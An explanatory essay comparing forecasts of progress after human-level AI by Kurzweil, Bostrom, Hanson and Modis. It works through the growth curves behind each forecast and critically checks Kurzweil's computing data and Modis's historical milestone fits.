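# After human-level AI: the cases for a singularity, for continuity with past growth, and for a stall

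## Four answers to one question, and the curves behind them

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Mathematicians, philosophers, economists and forecasters have argued since the 1960s about how its arrival would affect the pace of progress. It might quickly lead to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Writers on the subject call the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff, which can be fast or slow. Another possibility is that the economy as a whole speeds up, with or without superintelligence. Progress might also stall, meaning that it slows and stays slow without necessarily stopping.

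Later authors keep coming back to the answers of four writers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects exponential growth at an ever-increasing rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition of superintelligence appears above, thinks a rapid jump to it is likely. The economist Robin Hanson expects an economy-wide acceleration of a kind that has happened before. The forecaster Theodore Modis expects change to slow along an S-shaped curve.

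The best-known word in the debate, "singularity", has no agreed meaning. In mathematics it is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defined it similarly, as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, though he thought the laws of physics would probably rule this out. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and found that few people, if any, consider the infinite one plausible. None of the four writers forecasts literally infinite change. From here on, "singularity" has its looser and more common meaning, a period of change so fast that it transforms human life.

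### Where the idea came from

People expected runaway progress before computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how in 1904 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output, and later predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. The mathematician John von Neumann introduced the word "singularity". In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before.

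The British statistician I. J. Good brought thinking machines into the argument, which von Neumann had not done in his remark, with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument doesn't depend on any historical trend. It also leaves out how long each round of design takes and how much it improves the machine, and most later disagreement is about those two amounts. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

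In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used the steady improvement of computer hardware to estimate when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive, and Good's argument to predict what would follow. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He also wrote that if engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and people would be left with very powerful machines that never "wake up". He expected that world to look like a golden age and also to be an end of progress.

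### The four writers

Kurzweil set out the trend argument in an essay, "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001), and made it famous with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the essay, he tracked the computing speed that a dollar buys. He argued that each method of computing eventually reaches its limits but another takes over, so growth continues and its rate keeps rising. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he dates human-level AI to 2029 and the Singularity, by which he means a merger of people with their machines, to 2045. In his account, human-level AI is one more point on a curve that was already climbing. He wrote that the steep part will look like a rupture to people with unaided brains, but that mathematically, growth rates remain finite and there is no break.

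Bostrom reaches a similar-sounding conclusion with a different argument. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, opened with the long history of economic growth and cited Hanson's figures for it, but said he put little weight on such patterns. He also avoided the word "singularity" because it had acquired too many meanings and techno-utopian associations. His own case rests on how much effort goes into improving an intelligent system and how hard the system is to improve. He sees no natural stopping place at human level, and compares AI progress to a train that "is likely to swoosh right by" the station. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, listed Bostrom with Hanson among writers who measure acceleration by economic growth, which fits the first pages of *Superintelligence* but not its argument.

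Fisher and Severini doubt that Bostrom avoided the older reasoning. He took his dates for human-level AI from expert surveys. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran, and the more recent survey had a response rate of 31%. People who attend such conferences and reply to the surveys may already believe in a singularity. This objection weakens his dates, but it matters much less for his account of what happens after AI reaches human level, which he does not derive from a poll.

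Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) treats the farming and industrial revolutions as earlier singularities, each of which moved humanity to a much faster but again steady rate of growth. His position is often called continuity, meaning that the next speed-up would resemble past ones and spread over the whole economy, not that change would be gradual. If it followed their pattern, world output would double in somewhere between a week and a month. He proposes that machine workers, which need not be smarter than people, could cause this by ending the shortage of human time and attention, the scarcest things in the economy. Wages take about two thirds of income in rich countries, and factories could make machine workers far faster than families and schools produce human ones.

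Modis, a physicist by training, spent much of his career fitting S-curves to data of every kind. In "Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change" (2002) he collected turning points from the history of the universe, life and humanity. Sandberg reports that the best-fitting curve put the present near its midpoint, which implies that change should soon begin to slow. Modis holds that whatever grows under competition reaches a natural limit. He forecasts the overall rate of change, not the course of AI after human level, so his work bears on a takeoff only indirectly. A fast takeoff would be strong evidence against his forecast, but a slow one would do little to confirm it, because AI might be slow for other reasons. Kurzweil used much of Modis's data and drew the opposite conclusion. According to Fisher and Severini, he maintains that they disagree only about how long the S-curves take to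 level off.

| Writer | Quantity | Expected speed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Computing per dollar | Ever faster exponential growth | A new method takes over whenever an old one runs out |
| Bostrom | The intelligence of a system | A short passage from human level to superintelligence | Effort at improvement outruns the system's resistance to it |
| Hanson | World output | Doubling in weeks or months | The next change of era resembles earlier ones, with machines replacing labour |
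| Modis | Milestones and technologies | A slowdown after the midpoint of an S-curve | Growth under competition has a ceiling |

These forecasts concern different quantities, so several could come true together. Hanson points out in IEEE Spectrum that the power of a personal computer per dollar doubled every couple of years, while an owner typing documents noticed only small improvements. Kurzweil's quantity can therefore rise rapidly while Hanson's barely changes. Hanson's could also rise rapidly without Bostrom's if billions of machines did ordinary human-level work.

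The writers also define human-level AI differently. Kurzweil's standard for 2029 is an AI that can do everything any human can do. Bostrom requires common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains, while Hanson requires only machines that do most important mental tasks as well as people. An AI could meet Hanson's standard years before Kurzweil's, so two writers might agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about whether human-level AI had arrived.

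### Four growth curves

Let X be any of these quantities, t the time in years and X₀ the value at the start. In exponential growth, X grows in proportion to its own size, like money at a fixed rate of interest r:

dX/dt = rX, which gives X = X₀ · e^(rt)

Here dX/dt is how fast X is changing, and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is constant, at about 0.69 divided by r.

In double exponential growth, the rate of growth itself rises exponentially, at a second rate c:

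dX/dt = r · e^(ct) · X, which gives X = X₀ · exp[(r/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

where exp[ ] means e raised to the power in the brackets. This is Kurzweil's curve. He derived it in two steps in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Computing power is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and their knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. That loop alone yields a plain exponential. He then let the resources going into computing grow exponentially too, and the growth rate began to climb. Doubling times shrink without end on this curve, but X stays finite at every date.

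Hyperbolic growth goes further, because the growth rate rises with X itself:

dX/dt = kX², which gives X = X₀ / (1 − t/T), with T = 1/(kX₀)

At time T the formula divides by zero and X is infinite. Any power of X greater than 1 has the same effect. The AI theorist Ray Solomonoff described such a mechanism in 1985, and Hutter quotes a later version by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series of intervals adds up to four years. This holds only if every part of the work speeds up along with the thinking, including running experiments and building chip factories.

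The logistic curve, or S-curve, has a ceiling K:

dX/dt = sX(1 − X/K), which gives X = K / [1 + (K/X₀ − 1) · e^(−st)]

While X is small, the bracket in the first formula is close to 1, and X grows nearly exponentially at rate s. X grows fastest at half its ceiling and then levels off.

These curves are hard to tell apart with only the early part of a series. In the table, each starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year. The double exponential's growth rate itself rises by 2% a year, the hyperbola becomes infinite in year 50, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 5.

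| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5.00 | 2.02 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 50.00 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 7.39 | 595 | none | 3.76 |

After ten years the highest value is only 3% above the lowest, and few historical series are accurate enough to detect a difference that small. After twenty years the double exponential and the hyperbola are still within 2% of each other, even though the hyperbola reaches infinity thirty years later and the double exponential never does.

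So the choice of curve depends heavily on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. Kurzweil rejects the hyperbola because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matches his data. The first reason counts only against the end of the hyperbola. As Sandberg points out about growth models in general, a formula that runs to infinity may describe the present well and stop applying before it gets there. Sandberg also questions Kurzweil's derivation. He finds it unclear why resources for computing should grow independently of technology, since better technology presumably makes society richer. If knowledge feeds back into resources, the double exponential becomes a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

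Modis uses the logistic curve. Hanson uses a separate exponential for each era, with a jump in the growth rate between eras. Bostrom doesn't commit to a single curve, because in his theory the speed depends on how effort and resistance change over time.

### Innovations against bottlenecks

Fisher and Severini recast the disagreement about curves as a disagreement about causes. In their account, a bottleneck is a place where a lack of innovation in one part of the economy holds back the parts that depend on it. They assume that bottlenecks and innovations both arrive at rates proportional to the current level of technology. A bottleneck does not change that level, while an innovation raises it, presumably by an amount proportional to the level itself. As technology advances, people need more of it to recognise the next bottleneck and to create the innovation that removes it.

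Three worlds are then possible. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, each new idea takes more time and effort than the last, and the world stagnates. If they grow equally fast, progress continues in a steady state. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier, which leads to what Fisher and Severini call the Singularity world.

They describe the scheme only in words, but an equation from growth economics that Sandberg discusses comes close to it: dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is knowledge, g is a constant and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. If innovations arrived at a rate proportional to X and each added an amount proportional to X, φ would be 2. Because each innovation takes more resources than the last, φ is lower than that. When φ is below 1, growth continues but doubling times lengthen. Growth is exponential when φ is exactly 1 and hyperbolic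 when it is higher. Kurzweil's double exponential falls between those last two cases, because dX/dt rises faster than X by no more than a logarithmic factor.

Fisher and Severini place both Kurzweil and the intelligence explosion in the Singularity world, and associate the steady state with economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expects periods of faster and slower growth. They write that Modis would deny that the Singularity world is inevitable; on his S-curve, bottlenecks start to dominate partway up. Hanson is harder to place. In his account too, easy ideas run out, but a larger economy can search more widely for new ones. These two effects roughly balance within each of his eras, until a very rare innovation breaks the balance and sets a new pace of growth.

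Fisher and Severini hold that no answer to this question can be scientifically proven. Evidence still bears on it, and they cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) that research productivity halves about every 13 years. That estimate describes research by people. AI researchers could make up for the decline if their numbers grow faster than ideas become harder to find.

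## Computing trends and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off along an S-curve. His law of accelerating returns is the claim that each technology's successor takes over in time to keep overall performance growing exponentially.

In *celebrating* (2020), a collection of essays, Kurzweil counts five such technologies in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until any smaller tube could not hold a vacuum. Transistors need no vacuum, so engineers could keep shrinking components. Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the fifth technology. Kurzweil expects it to end when transistors are a few atoms wide, and expects three-dimensional circuits to take over.

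Suppose that each technology levels off at 1,000 times the performance of the last, and that a new one takes over every 20 years. Overall performance then grows 1,000-fold every 20 years, or doubles about every two years. If a replacement came ten years late, the curve would have a flat stretch, and an S-curve doesn't guarantee that a replacement exists.

Kurzweil expects one on time because technology supplies the tools for its own improvement. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short statements by scientists and inventors, he wrote that innovators improve things by multiples, not by fixed amounts. His favourite example, also published by Edge, is computer design. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, whereas designers now choose some high-level parameters and computers work out twelve levels of intermediate design. Kurzweil describes the two resources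 behind this growth as "relatively unbounded": the order that the process has already built up, and the variety of its surroundings, which in technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. Without that premise, the chain could level off too, as Modis thinks it will.

### A century of computing per dollar

His main evidence is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he fitted a single curve to the calculators and computers of the twentieth century. If S is calculations per second per $1,000, a form of the curve that reproduces his published dates is

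S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

The last two rows are forecasts. Kurzweil summarizes the data in round numbers, with a doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. He takes the shrinking doubling times as evidence that growth is double exponential.

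### The equations

In the appendix, this shape comes from the feedback loop between computing and knowledge. If V is the computing speed that a unit of money buys, W is what people know about designing and building computers, and t is time, the loop is

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and speed both grow exponentially at the rate c₁c₂. Kurzweil calls the first equation conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better algorithm each multiply speed by their own factor.

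He then adds N, the resources that go into computing, and assumes that they grow exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gave the reason, which is that companies put more money into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to speed and resources together:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) · W, which gives W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

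The growth rate of W is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), and it rises exponentially at the rate c₄.

As Sandberg's objection implies, a small change is enough to produce infinity at a finite date. If N grows in proportion to knowledge instead of simply with time, dW/dt becomes proportional to W², which gives the hyperbola. For the general case dW/dt = W^a, with a greater than 1, Kurzweil gives a solution proportional to

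1/(T − t)^(1/(a − 1))

and this is infinite at time T, which is why Kurzweil, who doubts that knowledge can be infinite, rejects such equations.

He also offers a second route to the double exponential, through the value of networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that a network of n users is worth an amount proportional to n², so that each user's benefit doubles when the network doubles. Kurzweil thinks the benefit to each user rises only with the logarithm of n, which makes the whole network worth n log n. Applied to knowledge, this gives

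dW/dt = W + W ln W, with the solution W = exp(Ce^t − 1)

where C is a constant. That is double exponential again. Metcalfe's rule would put W² in place of W ln W, and W would then reach infinity at a finite date. In this version of the argument, whether growth stays finite depends on how much a larger network is worth to each person in it.

Kurzweil's own figures allow a check on the first version. If the doubling time fell from three years to one over about a century, the growth rate tripled, rising about 1.1% a year. In his equations the growth rate rises exactly as fast as resources (N), so resources should also have grown by about 1.1% a year, but they grew much faster. He describes the computer industry of the 1940s as a handful of projects and puts its revenue in 2005 at more than $1 trillion a year. Even if revenue had already been $1 billion in 1945, it would have grown by about 12%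 a year. Each extra dollar must therefore have bought less and less progress, and the equations have no term for that. The double exponential might still describe the data, but this feedback loop doesn't explain the growth.

### From hardware to 2029 and 2045

To predict human-level AI from computing power, Kurzweil needs an estimate of how much computing a brain does. He puts it at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he considers enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating every neuron and connection would need about 10¹⁹, which he gets by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² transactions per second and 10³ calculations per transaction. On his curve, $1,000 buys the lower amount in 2023 and the higher one early in the 2030s. A thousandfold error in the estimate would therefore move the date by only about nine years, which is a strength of forecasting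 from a steep exponential as long as the exponential holds.

Kurzweil calls the software of intelligence even more critical than hardware, in a passage cited in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting. In 2005 he expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of scan databases were doubling every year, and researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He predicted good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and by the end of the 2020s a computer that could pass the Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass by 2029, under rules he considers much harder than the usual ones.

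The 2045 date comes from a separate calculation. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each would total 10²⁶. Kurzweil expected the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030. If $1,000 bought 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, each year's new hardware would match the combined capacity of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, it would have a billion times that capacity if $1,000 bought 10²⁶. Kurzweil reserves the term Singularity for this second stage because he thinks the earlier expansion of intelligence would not be profound enough.

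AI Impacts finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion, since hardware equal to the whole human species might already be disruptive. The figures also don't quite agree with each other. On the appendix's curve, $1,000 doesn't buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until 2049, and a trillion dollars' worth of hardware in 2045 would have about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil chose the date as a point on a rising curve that has no distinguishing feature there.

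Between the two dates, Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. In the 2005 book, robots the size of blood cells reach the brain through its capillaries and work with the neurons. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, people connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most high-level thinking, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. By then the artificial part of a mind would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. Because the artificial part would keep doubling while brains stayed the same size, it would eventually do nearly all of the thinking.

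Kurzweil treats all of this as the continuation of an old trend rather than a sudden jump. A billion-fold gain between 2029 and 2045 is about thirty doublings in sixteen years, or one roughly every six months. This is extremely fast, but each doubling is the same kind of step as the one before, and people who have merged with machines speed up along with them. Kurzweil does expect machines to redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles, the process that starts an explosion in Good's argument, but he thinks it keeps the trend going after unaided people have become too slow to sustain it.

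Kurzweil also does not treat human level as a sharp threshold. A machine that instantly solved any mathematical problem would be recognized as a machine in a Turing test, so it would have to hide some of its abilities to pass. He concludes that by the time AI can pass the test, it will already be far better than the best people in most fields.

### Objections and replies

*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that Kurzweil chose favourable data. His second chapter plots memory per dollar, processor speed, hard drives and internet hosts, and leaves out technologies that did not grow exponentially. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) gives some counterexamples. The top speed of travel has barely changed since jet airliners appeared about 70 years ago. US productivity rose by 112% between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019. The productivity figures are the more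 serious problem for Kurzweil, because they cover all technologies in proportion to their economic importance and so leave little room for choosing favourable data.

In 2005, Kurzweil answered the charge of selection by pointing to fifteen lists of milestones in evolution and history, compiled by different people, that all show acceleration. In his 2024 book, he states the law more narrowly, saying that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Airliners are not a counterexample to this narrower law, but it implies fast change elsewhere only if cheap computing transforms other fields. His best example is genetics, where the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997%, or roughly 33,000-fold, since the 2005 book. The productivity figures suggest that most of the economy did not see similarly fast change, at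 least up to 2019.

The step from computing power to intelligence was the weakest part of the 2005 argument. Better scanners produce more data about the brain, but doubling their resolution need not double our understanding of it. As AI Impacts points out, Kurzweil never compared the two rates of progress in years, so he could not show that the software would be ready by the time the hardware was. He replied that the brain is complex but not infinitely so, and that models of individual regions already closely matched the real ones.

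Later events supported him, though through a method he had not emphasised. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. In 1969 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that single-layer networks could not solve certain problems, and most of the funding disappeared. Rosenblatt, the designer of an early network, had already told Kurzweil in 1964 that more layers would help, but such networks needed more computing and training data than anyone could afford. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing that a dollar buys grew about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. Networks with a hundred layers became practical and solved problems that no earlier method had solved. Engineers could train a network to solve a problem without knowing how a brain solves it.

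This is good evidence that more computing can produce more intelligence, but much weaker evidence about when. Kurzweil recounts that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT expert on AI and the brain, thought a machine able to describe the contents of an image was at least two decades away. Google presented one the next month. Kurzweil reasonably takes this as a sign that experts underestimate AI, but a chart of computing per dollar doesn't show when such an ability will arrive either.

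Kurzweil has tended to predict changes too early. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports two reviews of his predictions by volunteers from the online forum LessWrong. Of 172 predictions that he made in 1999 for the following ten years, they judged 42% true and 46% false. Of 105 that he made for 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. Many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction of change but too optimistic about its speed. His longer-range predictions were also less accurate, and he published the 2045 date forty years in advance.

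### The series since 2005

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity." After inflation, a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is a doubling every sixteen months. In 2005, however, he had said that computing per dollar was doubling every year, which would have meant a gain of about 260,000-fold. *Halfway to the Singularity* compares his forecast for 2023 with his own later data and finds that $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he had predicted.

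Other series help show whether growth is still accelerating. AI Impacts describes a 2008 study in which Sandberg and Bostrom found that the instructions per second a dollar buys grew tenfold every 5.6 years. *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* mentions recent analyses that put the doubling time at two to three years, but argues against relying on them. For a longer stretch of his 2024 data, Kurzweil states that a dollar buys about 1.6 trillion times as much computing as it did in 1959.

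| Series | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's claim in 2005 | around 2005 | 12 months |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | long run, to 2008 | 20 months |
| Kurzweil's 2024 figures | 1959 to 2005 | 20 months |
| Kurzweil's 2024 figures | 2005 to 2023 | 16 months |
| Analyses that the post disputes | recent years | 24 to 36 months |

In Kurzweil's 2024 figures, growth speeds up slightly, but far less than the double exponential required. Under the double exponential, the doubling time would have fallen from more than two years in 1950 to eleven months in 2023. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil describes the trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is a plain exponential, whereas a double exponential would bend upwards. He also writes that the world entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s, but a plain exponential has no such part. The point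 where it seems to turn upwards on a linear scale depends on how far the chart extends.

The post argues against the slower estimates by adding a consumer graphics card from 2023 to Kurzweil's old chart, and finds that the trend since 1900 has continued almost unchanged. But the chart covers so many powers of ten that even a tenfold shortfall would look small on it. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of machines. Kurzweil's 2024 series follows the best value available at each date, from the German Z2 of 1939 to Google's TPU v5e of 2023. The TPU is a chip for neural networks, and a specialised chip can set a record that ordinary processors don't match. The choice matters a great deal for forecasts, because over twenty years a doubling time of sixteen months multiplies computing per dollar by about 33,000, while one of two and a half years multiplies it by 256.

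If the sixteen-month pace continues from the 2023 level, $1,000 will buy Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2032, nine years later than he predicted. It will buy about 10¹⁹ in 2045 and will not reach 10²⁶ until about 2076. *Halfway to the Singularity* treats 10¹⁹ as the upper limit for 2045 and calls 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ much more likely. For that lower range, the doubling time would have to lengthen to between three and seven years.

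The total amount of computing in the world can grow faster than computing per dollar, because spending grows too. According to the same essay, the researchers Martin Hilbert and Priscila López found that the total rose 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. Extrapolating that acceleration to the mid-2040s does produce Kurzweil's billion-fold figure, but the essay doubts that a trend from those 21 years should be extended so far. With spending of $1 trillion a year and computing per dollar growing at the sixteen-month pace, new hardware in 2045 would have only about a hundred times the computing capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil has kept the date, but the 2024 book predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by then, rather than the billion-fold gain that *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him promising.

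The shortfall in hardware matters much less for the 2029 forecast. At 2023 prices, enough computing for Kurzweil's functional estimate of the brain cost about $100,000, and enough for the detailed simulation cost about $100 million. Large AI companies can afford either, so the forecast depends on whether their methods are good enough. Kurzweil notes that AI experts surveyed in 2018 expected human-level AI in about 2060, and that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029. The site's questions set different standards for such an AI, and in July 2026 its forecasters gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

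## Lists of historical milestones read in two ways

Kurzweil's charts of computing cover little more than a century. He used lists of historical milestones, including the one that had led Modis to expect a slowdown, as evidence that acceleration is far older than computers. They therefore disagree about which curve to draw through the same dates. The dates may not support any curve at all.

### From 302 events to 28 milestones

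Modis (2002) wrote in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that he had first drawn up 20 milestones with colleagues. Critics suspected bias in the choice, so he looked for lists by other people. He took 47 events from Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. Other events came from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History, books on human evolution and university websites. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent him a list, and Modis added one of his own. The 2002 paper prints thirteen lists, while Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, mentions fifteen. The total was 302 events.

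Many events appeared on several lists with slightly different dates. Modis sorted all the events into time intervals that were longer further back in time, choosing the widths so that each interval contained one cluster of events. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of one "canonical" milestone. He got 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to a joint milestone in 1995 for the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

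He then needed a way to turn dates into amounts of change. He reasoned that a milestone is more important if it changes more, and also if the world it creates lasts longer before the next one:

importance = change × time to the next milestone

He assumed that all 28 were about equally important, because he had kept only the greatest. Change is then inversely proportional to the gap that follows. If importance is set at 1, which matches the units in his tables, the most recent milestones look like this:

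| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next (years) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24. Renaissance, printing, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 0.0032 |
| 25. Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 0.0081 |
| 26. Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 0.0200 |
| 27. DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.0222 |
| 28. Internet, human genome | 5 | not yet known | not yet known |

The last row is blank because the formula gives no value for a milestone until the next one has arrived.

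### The exponential and the logistic fit

The gaps range from billions of years to decades, so Modis plotted change against the number of the milestone instead of its date. Through these points he drew an exponential, and also the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic curve. For a milestone with number n, the bell is

change = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(n − n₀))) · (1 + e^(α(n − n₀)))]

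where M is the ceiling of the logistic curve, α its steepness and n₀ its midpoint. The best fit put n₀ at 27.89, just before the Internet, or around 1990. The two curves are almost identical for most of cosmic history, but their forecasts, as Modis gave them in 2012, differ completely.

| Milestone | Exponential: year | Gap to the next (years) | Logistic: year | Gap to the next (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
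| 29 | 2009 | 6.5 | 2033 | 45 |
| 30 | 2015 | 3.1 | 2078 | 68 |
| 31 | 2018 | 1.5 | 2146 | 123 |
| 32 | 2020 | 0.7 | 2270 | 244 |
| 33 | 2021 | 0.3 | 2515 | 500 |

Each gap is 1 divided by the forecast change. The exponential fit gives milestone 29 a change of 0.1540, for example, and 1/0.1540 is about 6.5 years, which leads from 2009 to 2015. Every later gap is shorter by a factor of about 2.1, so all the gaps after 2009 add up to

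6.5 × (1 + 1/2.1 + 1/2.1² + …) = 6.5 / (1 − 1/2.1) ≈ 12.4 years

Infinitely many milestones would therefore have occurred by some time in 2021. On the logistic fit, milestone 29 brings a change of 0.0223, so the next one follows 45 years later, in 2078, and the gaps keep growing. In 2002 Modis gave the logistic dates as 2038, 2083 and 2152, because he counted the first gap of 38 years from 2000 instead of from the last milestone, in 1995. His later tables correct this.

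An exponential in milestone number is not an exponential in time. If the number of milestones per year rises by a fixed factor with every milestone, then

dn/dt = A · e^(an), which gives dn/dt = 1 / [a(T − t)]

where A and a are constants and T is the date at which the series ends. This is the hyperbolic growth that Kurzweil rejects for computing, yet the milestones he took from Modis follow it.

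Modis preferred the logistic curve partly because it fitted better. He measured the misfit by chi-square, which adds up the squared distances between the data and the curve, with each distance measured in units of that point's error. Chi-square was 20.2 for the logistic curve and 28.3 for the exponential. That would normally be a clear improvement for one extra parameter, but it comes almost entirely from the last gap, between milestones 27 and 28. The data give 45 years for that gap, the logistic curve about 42, and the exponential about 29. Both curves give about 61 years for the gap before it.

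The dates at each end of that last gap came from Modis's own list. He wrote that he included his list partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century, which only Sagan covered, in a single entry. Modis could not estimate an error from the spread between lists for milestones with just one source, so he gave them the average error. The points that decide between the two curves therefore have dates from one person and an arbitrary margin of error. By 2012 Modis called the quality of the fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments" and put more weight on the forecasts.

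### The missing milestones

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis noted that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The logistic curve's next milestone was not due until 2033. He suggested that advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might together count as that milestone, much as physics, electricity and the car together made up the milestone of about 1900.

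*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024, first published in 2022) raised the count of missing milestones to five. Their absence is good evidence against extending the exponential past 2000. It is weaker evidence for the logistic curve, because any curve with wider gaps between milestones would have passed the same test, including a steady rate of one every 45 years.

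The same paper offers a physical reason for expecting a peak. Modis defines entropy as the information a system contains, and complexity as its capacity to take in information at a given time. His example is a cup of coffee with cream. At first the cream lies on top, and at the end the two are fully mixed. Both states are easy to describe, while the swirls in between are not. Entropy rises throughout, but complexity rises and then falls. Modis concludes that complexity is the rate at which entropy grows:

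C = dS/dt

If entropy (S) follows an S-curve, complexity (C) follows a bell.

Even if the analogy holds, it gives no date for the peak. A closed cup of coffee must settle down, but the Earth will keep receiving energy from the Sun for billions of years, so the physics doesn't require a maximum near the year 2000. Modis also changed what his curve represents. In 2002, the bell curve described how much complexity each milestone added, so complexity would keep growing after the peak, but more slowly. In the later paper, the same curve describes complexity itself, which would fall after the peak.

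The new definition of entropy also conflicts with Modis's earlier assumption that all milestones are equally important. He defines a milestone's importance as its complexity multiplied by its duration. If entropy is complexity added up over time, each milestone adds an amount equal to its importance. Entropy would then rise by equal steps from one milestone to the next and never level off.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

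Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, went back to the same 28 milestones. Kurzweil had plotted the time from each event to the next. Korotayev followed the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and plotted its reciprocal, the number of milestones per year, against calendar time. The best fit was

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

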